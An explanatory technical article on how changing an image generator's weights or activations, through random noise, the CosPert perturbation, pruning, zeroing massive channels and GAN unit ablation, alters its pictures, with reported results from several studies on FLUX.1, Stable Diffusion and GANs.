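# How changing an image generator's weights changes its pictures, and why some changes are sudden

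## How an image generator works and what it means to perturb one

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, and usually a written prompt, into a picture. The picture also depends on the network's weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set during training and normally left fixed afterwards. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs introduced in August 2024 and researchers still use as a standard test model, has about 12 billion weights. People change weights to fit a model onto a smaller computer, add or remove a subject, find out what each part of the network contributes to a picture, or get less predictable pictures. A change may leave a picture almost the same, ruin its textures, or replace it with a different picture, and the size of the change is a poor predictor of which will happen.

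In symbols, generation is

x = G(z, c; θ)

where x is the finished image, z the seed, c the prompt and θ the weights. The textbook by Lu (2026), *Generative Models*, treats x as an array of height × width × 3 numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. "Seed" here means the starting random noise itself, not the integer that a user types in to produce it. With the same z, c and θ, a deterministic sampler returns the same picture every time. Some samplers add fresh noise along the way, and for those the seed has to include the later noise too.

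A perturbation is any change to the weights or the activations after training. An activation is a number that the network computes while making one image, so activations differ from image to image while the weights stay the same. A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of a layer's activations. When the same coordinate recurs at every position in the image, it is usually called a channel.

### One pass or many

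Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the leading design until the early 2020s. Training sets the generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. After training, the generator works alone, turning z into a picture in a single pass through its layers. This makes cause and effect fairly easy to trace. *GAN Dissection*, an early example of such tracing, used a segmentation method to match groups of units with kinds of object, then intervened on those units to measure how much they controlled the objects in the picture.

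Training a diffusion model involves mixing a clean image x with random noise ε and having the network recover the noise from the mixture. In the most common version, which Greenberg (2025) sets out in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, the mixture at time t is √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where α_t sets the proportions. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of it in each of many passes. FLUX.1 is a flow model, a close relative of the diffusion model. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a straight-line mixture, (1 − t)x + tε, and a network that predicts the velocity ε − x, which is the direction from image to noise. The sampler follows that direction backwards. The difference between the two kinds of model matters little for perturbation, so "diffusion model" will refer to both.

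Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Visual Conventions*, write the sampling loop in a form that suits either kind:

z_s = S_s(z_(s−1), f_θ(z_(s−1), τ_s, c)), for s = 1, …, T

Here f_θ is the network, τ_s is an input giving the noise level the current state should have, and S_s is the rule that turns the network's prediction into the next state. Each pass through the loop is a denoising step. Feng and colleagues ran FLUX.1 with 28 steps. *SVDQuant* (2024), a study of model compression, used 50 steps for FLUX.1-dev and 4 for a faster version.

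The weights θ have no step index in this formula because every step uses the same network. A weight change therefore acts T times, rather than once as in a GAN, and from the second step onwards it acts on a state that it has already altered.

Most large generators also work on compressed images. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, shrinks images into arrays called latents. The diffusion model denoises a latent, and the autoencoder's decoder expands the result into pixels. In FLUX.1, a latent has 16 channels and is one-eighth as wide and high as the image, so a 1024 × 1024-pixel picture (about 3.1 million numbers) becomes an array of about 262,000 numbers. Most experiments below change the denoising network and leave the decoder and text encoder unchanged.

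### Inside the denoising network

Older diffusion models, including the first versions of Stable Diffusion, use a U-Net. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) describes it as a convolutional network with a contracting path, which reduces the image's height and width, and an expanding path, which restores them. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the contracting path to the expanding path.

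Newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, use a diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into patches, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of similar blocks. Each block adds its output to a running state instead of replacing it. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, write this as

h_(k+1) = h_k + α_k · D_k(h_k, t)

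where D_k is the block and α_k a set of scaling factors, one per channel. Those factors vary with the denoising step, so even a fixed weight change can count for more at one step than at another.

The prompt enters the model through attention, an operation in which each token gathers information from other tokens in proportion to how well they match. In cross-attention, the image tokens supply the queries. The text tokens supply the keys, which the queries are matched against, and the values, which the image tokens receive. FLUX.1 instead puts text and image tokens into one joint attention operation. Its early "double-stream" blocks use separate weights for the two kinds of token, and its 38 later "single-stream" blocks use the same weights for both. According to *SHIFT* (2026), which steers FLUX.1's activations, the prompt also enters as a single summary vector, which joins the time signal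 and modulates the computation inside the blocks.

Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the sampler obtains one prediction without the prompt, D(z, t), and one with it, D(z, t, c), and combines them as

D(z, t) + w · (D(z, t, c) − D(z, t))

with w, the guidance scale, usually well above 1. This has a consequence for perturbations. Suppose a weight change shifts the unprompted prediction by a and the prompted one by b. The guided prediction then shifts by a + w(b − a). If a and b are equal, guidance makes no difference. If the change touches only the prompted prediction and w is 5, guidance multiplies its effect by five. FLUX.1 can take the guidance scale as one more input to the network, as Greenberg found in its published code, and that simple multiplication does not carry over to it.

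### Changing weights and changing activations

Three kinds of intervention recur in the literature. Ablation sets chosen weights or activations to zero to see what is lost. Model editing changes stored weights to alter one rule or concept while keeping the rest the same. Activation steering adds to, scales or replaces activations during generation without changing the weights. Language model researchers long treated editing and steering as separate methods, and *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) still reviews them under separate headings before connecting them.

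The connection is easiest to see in a linear layer, the basic component of all these networks. It takes a vector of activations h, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, also writing about language models, put the interventions into one formula:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The output shifts by m₁ΔW·h + m₂Δb, where m₁ and m₂ set the strengths. The algebra is the same in an image generator.

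A layer with two inputs, two units, no bias, and weight rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) maps the input h = (1, 1) to the output (3, 2), and h = (2, 0) to (2, 6).

- Zeroing the second row gives (3, 0) and (2, 0). The second unit is silent whatever the input, which is an ablation. (If the layer has a bias, that unit's entry has to go too.)
- Adding (0, 5) to the bias gives (3, 7) and (2, 11). Both outputs have moved by the same amount, exactly as if someone had added a constant steering vector.
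- Adding 5 to the last weight, the one that connects the second input to the second unit, gives (3, 7) and (2, 6). The first input feels the change and the second does not.

A weight change ΔW shifts a layer's output by ΔW·h, so its effect depends on the activations h. This makes model editing possible, because an editor can look for a ΔW that acts strongly on the activations belonging to one concept and hardly at all on others. The same ΔW also has different effects at different denoising steps, since h changes from step to step.

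A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the weight change ΔW to a product of two thin matrices, BA, where A reduces h to a few numbers and B maps those numbers back to the full width of the layer. Users train the two matrices separately from the original weights, then add their product to those weights at an adjustable strength m. For a square matrix of width 3,072, the width of FLUX.1's token vectors, a full ΔW has about 9.4 million entries, while a LoRA of rank 16 has about 98,000.

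Changing activations is only sometimes equivalent to changing weights. A steering vector matches a bias change only if it applies at every image position and every step. Scaling a unit's output matches scaling its row and bias, but copying in activations from another picture matches no fixed weight change. In a transformer, zeroing a row inside one block removes only that block's contribution to a channel of the running state, and what earlier blocks wrote there remains. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difference for language models. Steering after a block acts on the sum of the old state and the block's contribution, whereas changing the block's output weights alters only the contribution.

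### What counts as a small change

A change to an image generator's weights can be small in three different senses, which are often confused. It can alter only a few weights. It can have a small relative size, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, which is the norm of the change divided by the norm of the original weights. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Or it can leave the activations that the next layer receives almost the same as before.

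A small change to a layer's weights can have a large effect on its output. In an invented but realistic example, a layer has 3,072 inputs and 3,072 units, and the rows of its weight matrix have equal norm. For a given input, most units output about 1 or −1, but one row lines up with the input, so its unit outputs 50. Setting that row to zero alters 0.03 percent of the layer's weights, and the relative size of the change is 1.8 percent, but the vector passed to the next layer changes by 67 percent of its length. Random noise of the same relative size, spread over the whole matrix, would change that vector by only 1 or 2 percent.

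In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) zeroed the channels with the largest average activations in five current image generators. Image quality collapsed, while zeroing the same number of the weakest channels had little effect. Language models can be even more fragile. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few of the 1.28 billion weights in OLMo-1B, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose 3,663-fold. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen by magnitude alone and found no measurable effect, so a large weight is not necessarily an important one. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a very small critical set of neurons causes sudden collapse rather than gradual decline.

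Relative size also depends on which weights the change is compared with. Feng and colleagues perturb FLUX.1 at a relative size of 1.0, meaning the change is as large as the weights it is applied to. But they perturb only the attention matrices of five layers, so the change is far smaller relative to the whole model. To choose the layers, they gave the original and the perturbed network the same intermediate state and an empty prompt, and measured how far the two predictions differed, as a fraction of the original prediction and per unit of added noise. This measures the response at a single step and leaves out the differences that build up from one step to the next, so a layer's score does not predict how different the finished picture will look.

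### One picture or a thousand

For a fixed prompt and fixed weights, the seeds that lead to the same kind of image form a basin. The term also applies to the intermediate states of denoising. For the prompt "a dog", there might be one basin of dogs facing left and another of dogs facing right. The observer decides what counts as the same kind, so a basin depends on how the pictures are described. A perturbation can shift the border between two basins, which may leave a nearby seed on the other side. A jump occurs when a seed's image changes from one kind to another over a small range of a gradually increasing perturbation.

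Suppose that 1,000 seeds give 500 dogs facing left and 500 facing right, and that a perturbation turns every dog around. The per-seed change is large because every seed now gives a different picture, but the population change, which is the change in the statistics over many seeds, is zero. The reverse occurs when a perturbation adds a faint grey cast to every picture, which hardly alters any one of them but shifts the statistics of the whole set.

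The picture a seed produces depends on the weights that process it. Levine and Weiss trained several slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started them all from the same noise. The resulting faces were very different. One network mostly reproduced its training photographs, while others gave blurred or distorted faces. This is an extreme case, because separately trained networks differ far more from each other than a network does from its perturbed copy.

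Four automatic measures appear again and again in this literature.

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | The overall statistics of two sets of images, using features from an image-recognition network | What happened to any single seed, and whether a picture fits its prompt |
| CLIP score | An image and its prompt, using a network trained to match pictures with captions | Fine detail, and most differences between two pictures that both fit the prompt |
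| LPIPS | Two images, by how different they look to a recognition network | Whether the change is for better or worse; a good picture with the subject moved scores as very different |
| SSCD | Two images, using a network trained to detect copies even after cropping or recolouring | Image quality, and edits slight enough to count as the same copy |

In *SVDQuant*, rounding FLUX.1-dev's weights to 4 bits with a standard method called NF4 changed nearly every weight slightly. This barely affected the model's images as a population but clearly changed the images from individual seeds. FID against a common set of reference images rose only from 20.3 to 20.6. But LPIPS between the rounded model's images and those of the 16-bit original was 0.272, compared with 0.089 for a careful 8-bit version, and in one example a swinging chair disappeared. The LPIPS comparison makes sense only if both models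 started from the same seeds, which the study implies but does not state. The method with the better FID can even be the one that changes individual images more. In *Low-Bitwidth Floating Point Quantization for Efficient High-Quality Diffusion Models* (2024), one rounding method for Stable Diffusion had the better FID, but a rival method produced images closer to the original model's.

CLIP score can miss damage to fine detail. When Gan and colleagues zeroed the largest channels at one layer of Stable Diffusion 3, the damaged model's images still beat the original model's on CLIP score in about half of the comparisons. On HPSv2.1, a measure that imitates human preferences, they won fewer than 3 in 100, because textures and small parts such as eyes and hair had degraded badly.

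## Damage not aimed at any content: random noise, removed weights and the largest channels

When damage to an image generator isn't aimed at a subject or style, where it falls and at how many denoising steps it acts often matter more than its size. A generator can lose a third of its weights and still make good pictures, and some layers of FLUX.1 tolerate random noise as large as the weights it is added to. But zeroing a single channel can remove the fine detail from a picture, and deleting a few percent more weights can make a working model output noise.

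### Random noise in the weights

Feng and colleagues wanted less conventional pictures from FLUX.1 and tried to get them by adding random noise to its weights. To choose the layers, they used the sensitivity test outlined earlier, which changes the four attention matrices of one layer at a time (for queries, keys, values and output). Each matrix W receives the change

ΔW = (γ − 1)W + ρ_G · ‖W‖ · G/‖G‖

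Here G is a matrix of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian noise), ρ_G is the relative size of the noise, and γ is a random factor between 0.90 and 1.10 that rescales the whole matrix. The layer's sensitivity score is

S = average of ‖ỹ − y‖ / (ρ_G · ‖y‖)

where y is the original network's prediction at one denoising step and ỹ is the prediction after the change. The average runs over all the steps of 64 generation runs. Feng and colleagues set ρ_G to 1.5, so the noise is larger than the weights, and the score ranks layers by their response to heavy damage. A ranking for very small changes could come out differently.

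Plain Gaussian noise did not have the intended effect. At low strength it left the pictures largely unchanged, and at high strength it caused artefacts and pulled the subject away from the prompt. The effect of a given strength also varied from layer to layer. The example pictures use noise with relative sizes of 3.0 and 5.0 in a single layer, which is a lot for one layer. The only evidence is pictures, with no count of how often each kind of failure occurred.

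The network tolerates this noise partly because Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, while a weight matrix W amplifies some directions more than others. For an input h with n entries, noise of relative size ρ shifts the matrix's output by about ρ‖W‖‖h‖/√n, whichever way h points. If h lies along a direction that W amplifies strongly, the output Wh is much larger than ‖W‖‖h‖/√n, so the relative error is smaller than ρ. The layer's output is then added to the running state, which dilutes the error further.

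Feng and colleagues then designed a different kind of noise, which they call CosPert. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and the diagonal of Σ holds the gains. An input along the first column of V comes out along the first column of U, multiplied by the first gain, σ₁. The perturbed matrix is

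W̃ = U M (Σ + κλP_gain) Mᵀ Vᵀ, with M = I + λP_dir

P_gain is a random diagonal matrix that changes the gains. P_dir is a random matrix that mixes the directions, and each of its entries is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. The constant κ, about 0.47, sets the strength of the gain changes relative to the mixing. A numerical search then finds the strength λ at which the relative size of the change, ‖W̃ − W‖/‖W‖, reaches the chosen value.

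Multiplying out the formula shows that, to first order, the mixing connects input direction j to output direction i with strength λP_ij(σ_j − σ_i). Directions with similar gains therefore hardly mix, and the mixing grows with the difference in gain. This concentrates the change on the directions that the matrix amplifies most, whereas plain noise of the same relative size spreads evenly over all directions, including the many that carry little signal.

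Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise using CREward, a learned model that scores the novelty of an object's shape, materials and textures, and VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Each prompt asked for a creative design of an object from one of 50 everyday categories.

| Change to FLUX.1 | CREward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 0.83 |
| Plain Gaussian noise | 0.02 | 0.82 |
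| CosPert, gains only | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| CosPert, directions only | 3.04 | 0.87 |
| CosPert, gains and directions, without coupling | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| CosPert, complete, in the five most sensitive layers | 3.69 | 0.89 |
| The same in the five least sensitive layers | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| The same in five random layers | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| The same in the single most sensitive layer | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| The same in the seven most sensitive layers | 2.40 | 0.86 |

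Most of the improvement came from mixing the directions, and only when the same random matrix acted on both sides of Σ. The version without coupling presumably uses a separate random matrix for each side. It also concentrates on the strongest directions but scored only 0.81, so concentration cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is the term λ²P_dir Σ P_dirᵀ in the coupled formula. On average, this term raises all the gains by nearly the same amount, but it averages to zero if the two sides are independent. It is not negligible at the strength used here, but Feng and colleagues did not test whether it matters.

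The choice of layers had as large an effect as the design of the noise. The same perturbation scored 3.69 in the most sensitive layers and 0.03 in the least sensitive, and perturbing one sensitive layer had a larger effect than perturbing five random ones. Perturbing two more layers along with the best five lowered the score, possibly because errors from the extra layers build up.

The relative size of 1.0 in the generation runs is small only in comparison with the whole network. If each attention matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, five layers hold about 190 million of FLUX.1's 12 billion weights. If all the weights are also of similar size, the relative size for the whole model is about 0.13. Feng and colleagues do not state the strength of the plain Gaussian noise in the comparison, so unequal strengths could explain some of the gap between 0.02 and 3.69.

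CREward is also an imperfect measure of creativity. It depends on the examples it was trained on, and it may give high scores to strange features that a person would call mistakes. Scores vary widely within each condition, with a standard deviation of 1.63 for the original FLUX.1, so the rise from −0.70 to 0.02 is less than half of one standard deviation. Human rankings do support the larger difference. In a statistical model fitted to participants' rankings of nine systems, CosPert had a 32 percent chance of coming first, compared with 3 percent for unperturbed FLUX.1. However, any creativity score is an indirect measure of how much damage a generator can absorb. A perturbation could move every object to a new place without changing the score, provided that the objects still looked ordinary.

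The favourable scores also depend on timing. CosPert multiplies the weight change by 1/(1 + exp(4(s − 6))) at denoising step s. The perturbation is at 98 percent of full strength at step 5, half strength at step 6 and 2 percent at step 7, so the last 22 of 28 steps use almost the original weights. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues varied when the perturbation started and how long it lasted. Early perturbation reshaped the outline of a skirt and the base of a table, while late perturbation gave pictures close to the originals. When the perturbation started early and continued into the later steps, repetitive textures covered the skirt and hid its outline. This test, too, consists of example pictures, but they suggest that early noise changes an object's shape and late noise mostly disrupts its surface texture.

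### Deleted weights

Pruning sets weights to zero so that a model takes less memory or runs faster. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, deleting the smallest 20 percent is a change of relative size about 0.07. The relative size rises to about 0.19 at 40 percent, 0.27 at 50 percent and 0.36 at 60 percent. These figures are well below Feng and colleagues' 1.0, but pruning usually affects every layer and acts at every step.

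*Efficient Pruning of Text-to-Image Models* (Ramesh and Zhao, 2024) gives the clearest report of a sudden failure. Ramesh and Zhao pruned Stable Diffusion 2, which has 340 million weights in its text encoder and 860 million in its U-Net, without retraining it. For each version, they generated 10,000 pictures from captions and computed FID against real photographs. The unpruned model scored 18.07.

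The text encoder broke abruptly. With 60 percent of its weights removed and the U-Net intact, FID was 21.7 and the pictures looked much as before. At 62.5 percent, quality dropped, and a picture of a dog in a field showed the dog badly framed and no field. Beyond that point the output became pure noise. Going from 60 to 62.5 percent removes 8.5 million more weights and, by the bell-curve estimate, raises the relative size of the change only from 0.36 to 0.38.

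When only the U-Net was pruned, quality fell gradually once more than 40 percent of its weights were gone, and Ramesh and Zhao judged it badly damaged at 50 percent. The abrupt threshold therefore comes from pruning the text encoder. Even an intact U-Net produced noise when it received text vectors from the damaged encoder, perhaps because they no longer resembled any it had received in training.

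Ramesh and Zhao suggest that specific weights hold critical information about meaning. Their experiment does not identify any such weights, and many small errors could also add up to produce a threshold. Their result with Wanda, a pruning method from language models that spares weights with strong inputs, counts mildly against the idea. If a few weights fed by unusually large activations were critical, Wanda should have protected them, but the encoder failed slightly earlier, at 60 percent.

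Pruning both parts together did more harm than the separate results would suggest.

| Deleted from text encoder | Deleted from U-Net | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 18.07 | 0.314 |
| 42.5% | 30% | 16.53 | 0.315 |
| 47.5% | 35% | 18.15 | 0.311 |
| 52.5% | 40% | 23.28 | 0.304 |
| 55% | 42.5% | 30.69 | 0.296 |
| 57.5% | 45% | 57.59 | 0.272 |
| 60% | 47.5% | 140.39 | 0.224 |
| 62.5% | 50% | 264.87 | 0.189 |

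Near the bottom of the table, deleting another 2.5 percent of each part roughly doubles FID. Damage to the encoder is far more harmful when the U-Net is also damaged. Deleting 60 percent of the encoder raises FID by fewer than 4 points when the U-Net is whole. With 44 percent of the encoder and 52 percent of the U-Net deleted, FID was 66.2. With 60 percent of the encoder and 47.5 percent of the U-Net deleted, it was 140.39, although the U-Net had lost less. Ramesh and Zhao recommend stopping at 47.5 percent of the encoder and 35 percent of the U-Net, which removes 38.5 percent of the model.

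Newer generators have different thresholds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Pruning for Diffusion Transformers*, pruned three transformer models by 20, 40 and 50 percent. With magnitude pruning, the FID of DiT-XL/2, an older model that generates from category labels, went from 5.33 to 5.17, 9.39 and then 42.06. The FID of PixArt-Σ, a text-to-image model with 612 million weights, was no worse at 40 percent (61.12, against 62.36 unpruned) but much worse at 50 percent (108.86). FLUX.1-dev worsened more evenly, from 48.64 to 50.76, 57.36 and 66.03. These figures are comparable only within one model, because the prompts and reference images differ. Three levels of pruning are also too few to show whether quality drops suddenly between 40 and 50 percent or declines steeply across that range.

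Which weights are removed matters as much as how many. Hu and colleagues' own method scores each weight by multiplying its square by the strength of its input. In attention and feedforward layers, it ranks each weight against all the others in the layer. In the layers that turn the time signal into a scaling factor for each channel, where importance is very uneven, it ranks weights only within a channel. For DiT-XL/2 with half its weights removed and 50 denoising steps, this change in grouping alone lowered FID from 47.11 to 20.29. When the full method removed half of FLUX.1-dev's weights, FID rose only from 48.64 to 52.42, and the CLIP score fell from 0.272 to 0.271.

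Pruning changes individual pictures much more than it changes those population scores. Hu and colleagues also report SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They appear to compare each pruned model's pictures with the unpruned model's. For FLUX.1-dev with their best method, SSIM was 0.85 at 20 percent pruning, 0.69 at 40 percent and 0.60 at 50 percent. So even 20 percent pruning, which barely changed FID and CLIP score, visibly altered the picture that a given seed produces. In the compression experiments described earlier, rounding FLUX.1's weights to 4 bits also changed individual pictures with little effect on the population scores.

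More denoising steps made the pictures from a pruned DiT-XL/2 more realistic as a set. With half the model's weights deleted by magnitude, FID was 62.40 with 50 steps, 50.25 with 100 and 42.06 with 250. The unpruned model improved much less over the same range, from 6.68 to 5.33, so the extra steps evidently corrected some of the damaged network's errors. However, individual pictures became slightly less like the ones the undamaged model would have made, with SSIM falling from 0.51 to 0.47.

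Removing weights in large blocks damages pictures more than removing scattered ones. In *Learnable Sparsity for Vision Generative Models* (2024), removing 20 percent of the Stable Diffusion XL network with BK-SDM, a method that takes out entire blocks, worsened FID from 27.43 to 42.87, even with some retraining. When the choice of what to remove was learned, removing the same 20 percent kept quality comparable to the original.

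The damage can also be easier to repair than the pictures suggest. In *Bridging Diffusion Pruning and Step Distillation with Teacher-Aligned Repair*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 30 percent of a small generator, then trained what was left to make a picture in a single step. The training failed, with an FID of 112.56. They then added a short repair stage before this training, in which the pruned network learned to match the original network's predictions on noisy images at one noise level. FID fell to 4.26, close to the 3.53 that the original model reached with 63 network evaluations per picture. Both attempts used networks of the same size, so the first failed because the remaining weights were badly adjusted to one another, not because the network had too little capacity.

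### The largest channels

Diffusion transformers have a few channels whose values are far larger than all the others, in every block and at every image position. Researchers call these values massive activations. Gan and colleagues located them at channel 810 of 1,536 in Stable Diffusion 3 and at channels 154 and 1,446 of 3,072 in FLUX.1. In Stable Diffusion 3, the scaling factor that multiplies each block's output peaks sharply at the same channel, which explains why the large values occur there. The channel's value stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but rose steadily during denoising.

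Two groups have zeroed these channels and reached conflicting conclusions. Gan and colleagues zeroed them in a single block of Stable Diffusion 3, and the pictures lost their fine detail but kept their subjects, colours and layout. On BLIPscore, a second measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, the damaged pictures won 46 percent of comparisons with the originals, which is consistent with the CLIP score result. On an aesthetic score they won only 8 percent. Zeroing the same number of other channels, chosen at random, had almost no visible effect. Gan and colleagues concluded that massive activations produce local detail and have little to do with content.

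Turri and colleagues zeroed the largest channels at every layer and every denoising step in FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. They generated 5,000 pictures per model for each setting. Both prompt match and image quality collapsed. In models that keep separate streams for text and image tokens, damaging either stream lowered the prompt match by a similar amount, but damaging the image stream reduced realism more. Turri and colleagues concluded that these few channels carry the content of the whole picture.

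The groups' measures overlap, so differences in measurement don't fully explain why their results conflict, but their interventions differ a great deal. If someone zeroes a channel of the running state only after block 6 of the 24 blocks in Stable Diffusion 3, the remaining 18 can write to it again, but if they zero it after every block, it never recovers. Zeroing it once could easily destroy the picture's detail and leave its content intact, while zeroing it after every block destroys both.

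The groups also mean different things by "the largest channels". Gan and colleagues zeroed one or two fixed channels that are far larger than the rest. Turri and colleagues ranked the channels separately for each picture and layer and took the top k, trying several values of k. The top k can include channels that aren't unusually large, so some of the content that disappeared in their experiment may have been in fairly ordinary channels.

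A later paper from the first group, *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, partly supports the second group's view. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeat the single-block result, then steer the sampler away from the damaged prediction to get sharper detail. They now leave the massive channels nearly intact during the early steps, to preserve the overall structure, and suppress them strongly only in the later ones. Steering with this schedule scored 28.65 on HPSv2.1, against 27.16 with constant suppression and 21.84 with no steering. This fits the idea that early suppression disturbs more than detail, but the evidence is indirect because the scores are for the steered pictures, not the damaged ones.

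The difference in design is therefore enough to explain the clash, but neither group has shown that it does, and neither ran the other's design on its own models. A direct test would zero the same channel of one model in one block, then in two, and so on up to all of them, and record how many blocks it takes before the prompt match begins to fall.

Such a test would still not show why zeroing does harm. Before each block, a normalisation step divides all the channels by their overall spread. If one channel out of 1,536 has the value 150 and the others are typically around 1, the spread is about 4. Zeroing the large channel reduces the spread to about 1, so every other channel enters the next block about four times as strong. Some of the damage might therefore come from this change of scale rather than from the loss of information stored in the large channel.

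The groups also disagree about whether massive channels depend on the prompt, but these findings are easier to reconcile. Gan and colleagues found that the average size of the channels hardly varies between prompts. The pattern across the picture can still vary. Turri and colleagues used only the 12 largest channels of FLUX.2-klein to divide the image positions into two groups. The overlap between this division and the outline of the main subject reached about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. With the 12 smallest channels, the overlap stayed around 0.2. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* also reports structured spatial patterns in the massive channels.

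Turri and colleagues also make the stronger claim that these channels can carry content from one picture to another. They generated two pictures from the same seed with different prompts, then copied 1,024 channels from the source run into the target run, in the middle layers and only in the region of the source's main subject. The result often combined the two pictures sensibly. But their control experiments, which copied the smallest channels to the same region instead of the largest, weaken the claim. They scored each result by multiplying its similarity to the source picture by its similarity to the target picture, so a high score required similarity to both. The largest channels scored 20.1 against 18.6 for the smallest in FLUX.1-schnell, 19.2 against 17.4 in FLUX.1-dev, 19.1 against 19.2 in FLUX.2-klein, and 15.7 against 15.7 in SANA1.5. The difference was large only in Qwen-Image,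 at 18.0 against 4.5. In the other four models, copying many channels to the right place seems to matter more than copying the largest ones.

Turri and colleagues also averaged the activations of the two runs at every layer and step. In three of the five models, the result was close to the source picture rather than a mixture of the two. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, it scored 99.9 against the source and 2.7 against the target in FLUX.1-schnell, 99.5 and 3.2 in FLUX.2-klein, and 86.2 and 2.9 in FLUX.1-dev. In SANA1.5 the result was also closer to the source, with scores of 34.1 and 4.2. In Qwen-Image it resembled neither picture, with both scores below 1.

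Repeated averaging is a simpler explanation for this than a sharp boundary that forces the generator to settle on one picture or the other. The source run stays as it was, while the target run moves halfway towards it at every layer. If the layers did nothing else, the target's share would be a half after the first average, a quarter after the second and about a thousandth after the tenth. A related test supports this explanation. When Turri and colleagues averaged the latents of FLUX.1-dev at every step, the result scored 100 against the source and 4.4 against the target. When they averaged them only at the first step, it scored 42.3 and 48.3. (In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, the balanced result came from averaging at the last step instead. Both runs start from the same noise and have little to mix at the first step, so the first-step and last-step labels may be reversed for some models.) A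 single average did not tip the picture over to the source in any of the four models tested this way.

A language model can depend on a few large values, and sometimes on a single weight. A "super weight" is one whose removal makes the model's predictions worse by orders of magnitude. Subramanian and colleagues tested ten language models and saw such a collapse in five, including OLMo-1B. In those five, they zeroed weights at positions that earlier work had found by tracing spikes in the activations. In the other five, which showed no measurable harm, they picked weights by size alone, so they may have missed the critical ones. The apparent severity also depends on the measure, as it does for pictures. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Magnitude pruning cannot show whether image generators have super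 weights too, because it removes the smallest weights first and super weights tend to be large.

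## Switching off units tied to particular content

Zeroing a few carefully chosen units can remove one kind of object from a generator's pictures, or stop the generator from copying a particular training image, with little effect on most other pictures. Later experiments found that the generator can often still produce the same content in another way, and that which units matter depends on the input and on the model's training. These findings are evidence against the idea that the object or image was stored in those units.

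### Objects in a GAN

In *GAN Dissection* (2018), David Bau and colleagues studied GANs that had each learned one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. A unit here is one channel of one layer, so its values form a small grid across the picture. Most of the experiments changed the fourth layer, which has 512 units.

The first stage looks for units that are active where a certain kind of object appears. A segmentation model labels every pixel of a generated picture with an object class. The unit's grid is then enlarged to the size of the picture, and every position where its value exceeds a threshold counts as marked. The match between the unit and the class is

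IoU = (average area both marked and labelled) / (average area marked or labelled)

IoU, or intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The threshold is chosen to make the marked area as informative as possible about the labels. One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. The criteria for a match were lenient, requiring only an IoU above 0.05 and at least three-quarters of pixels classified correctly, but people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. For 201 of the 512 living-room units, at least half the annotators chose the same word. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of those units, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels.

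Overlap alone can't show that a unit produces the object, because the unit could simply be active wherever other units are already producing it. The second stage therefore forces a set of units U off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to a constant typical of the object. If x_off and x_on are the resulting pictures, the average causal effect of U on the class c is

ACE = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

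where s_c is 1 at positions that show the class and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over seeds and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the result by the class's usual share of the picture, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

Suppose trees cover 10 percent of the picture normally, 30 percent with the units forced on and 2 percent with them forced off. The ACE is 0.28, or 2.8 after dividing by the normal coverage of 0.10. Forcing the units on accounts for 20 of the 28 percentage points, so a high ACE does not by itself show that switching the units off removes an object.

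Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit an intervention strength between 0 and 1. They adjusted all the strengths together to increase the average causal effect (ACE), with a penalty that kept the strengths small, and then ranked the units by strength.

In the conference-room generator, zeroing the top 20 units for a class erased most of the pixels showing people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the conference-room tables and chairs. In some scenes, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows.

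Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. Some objects may instead be hard to remove because they involve more units. The dining-room generator has 31 units in one layer that match tables or parts of tables, and the living-room generator has 65 that match sofas. Switching off 20 units might leave enough of the others to draw the object. A test that switches off a fixed number of units does not distinguish between these explanations.

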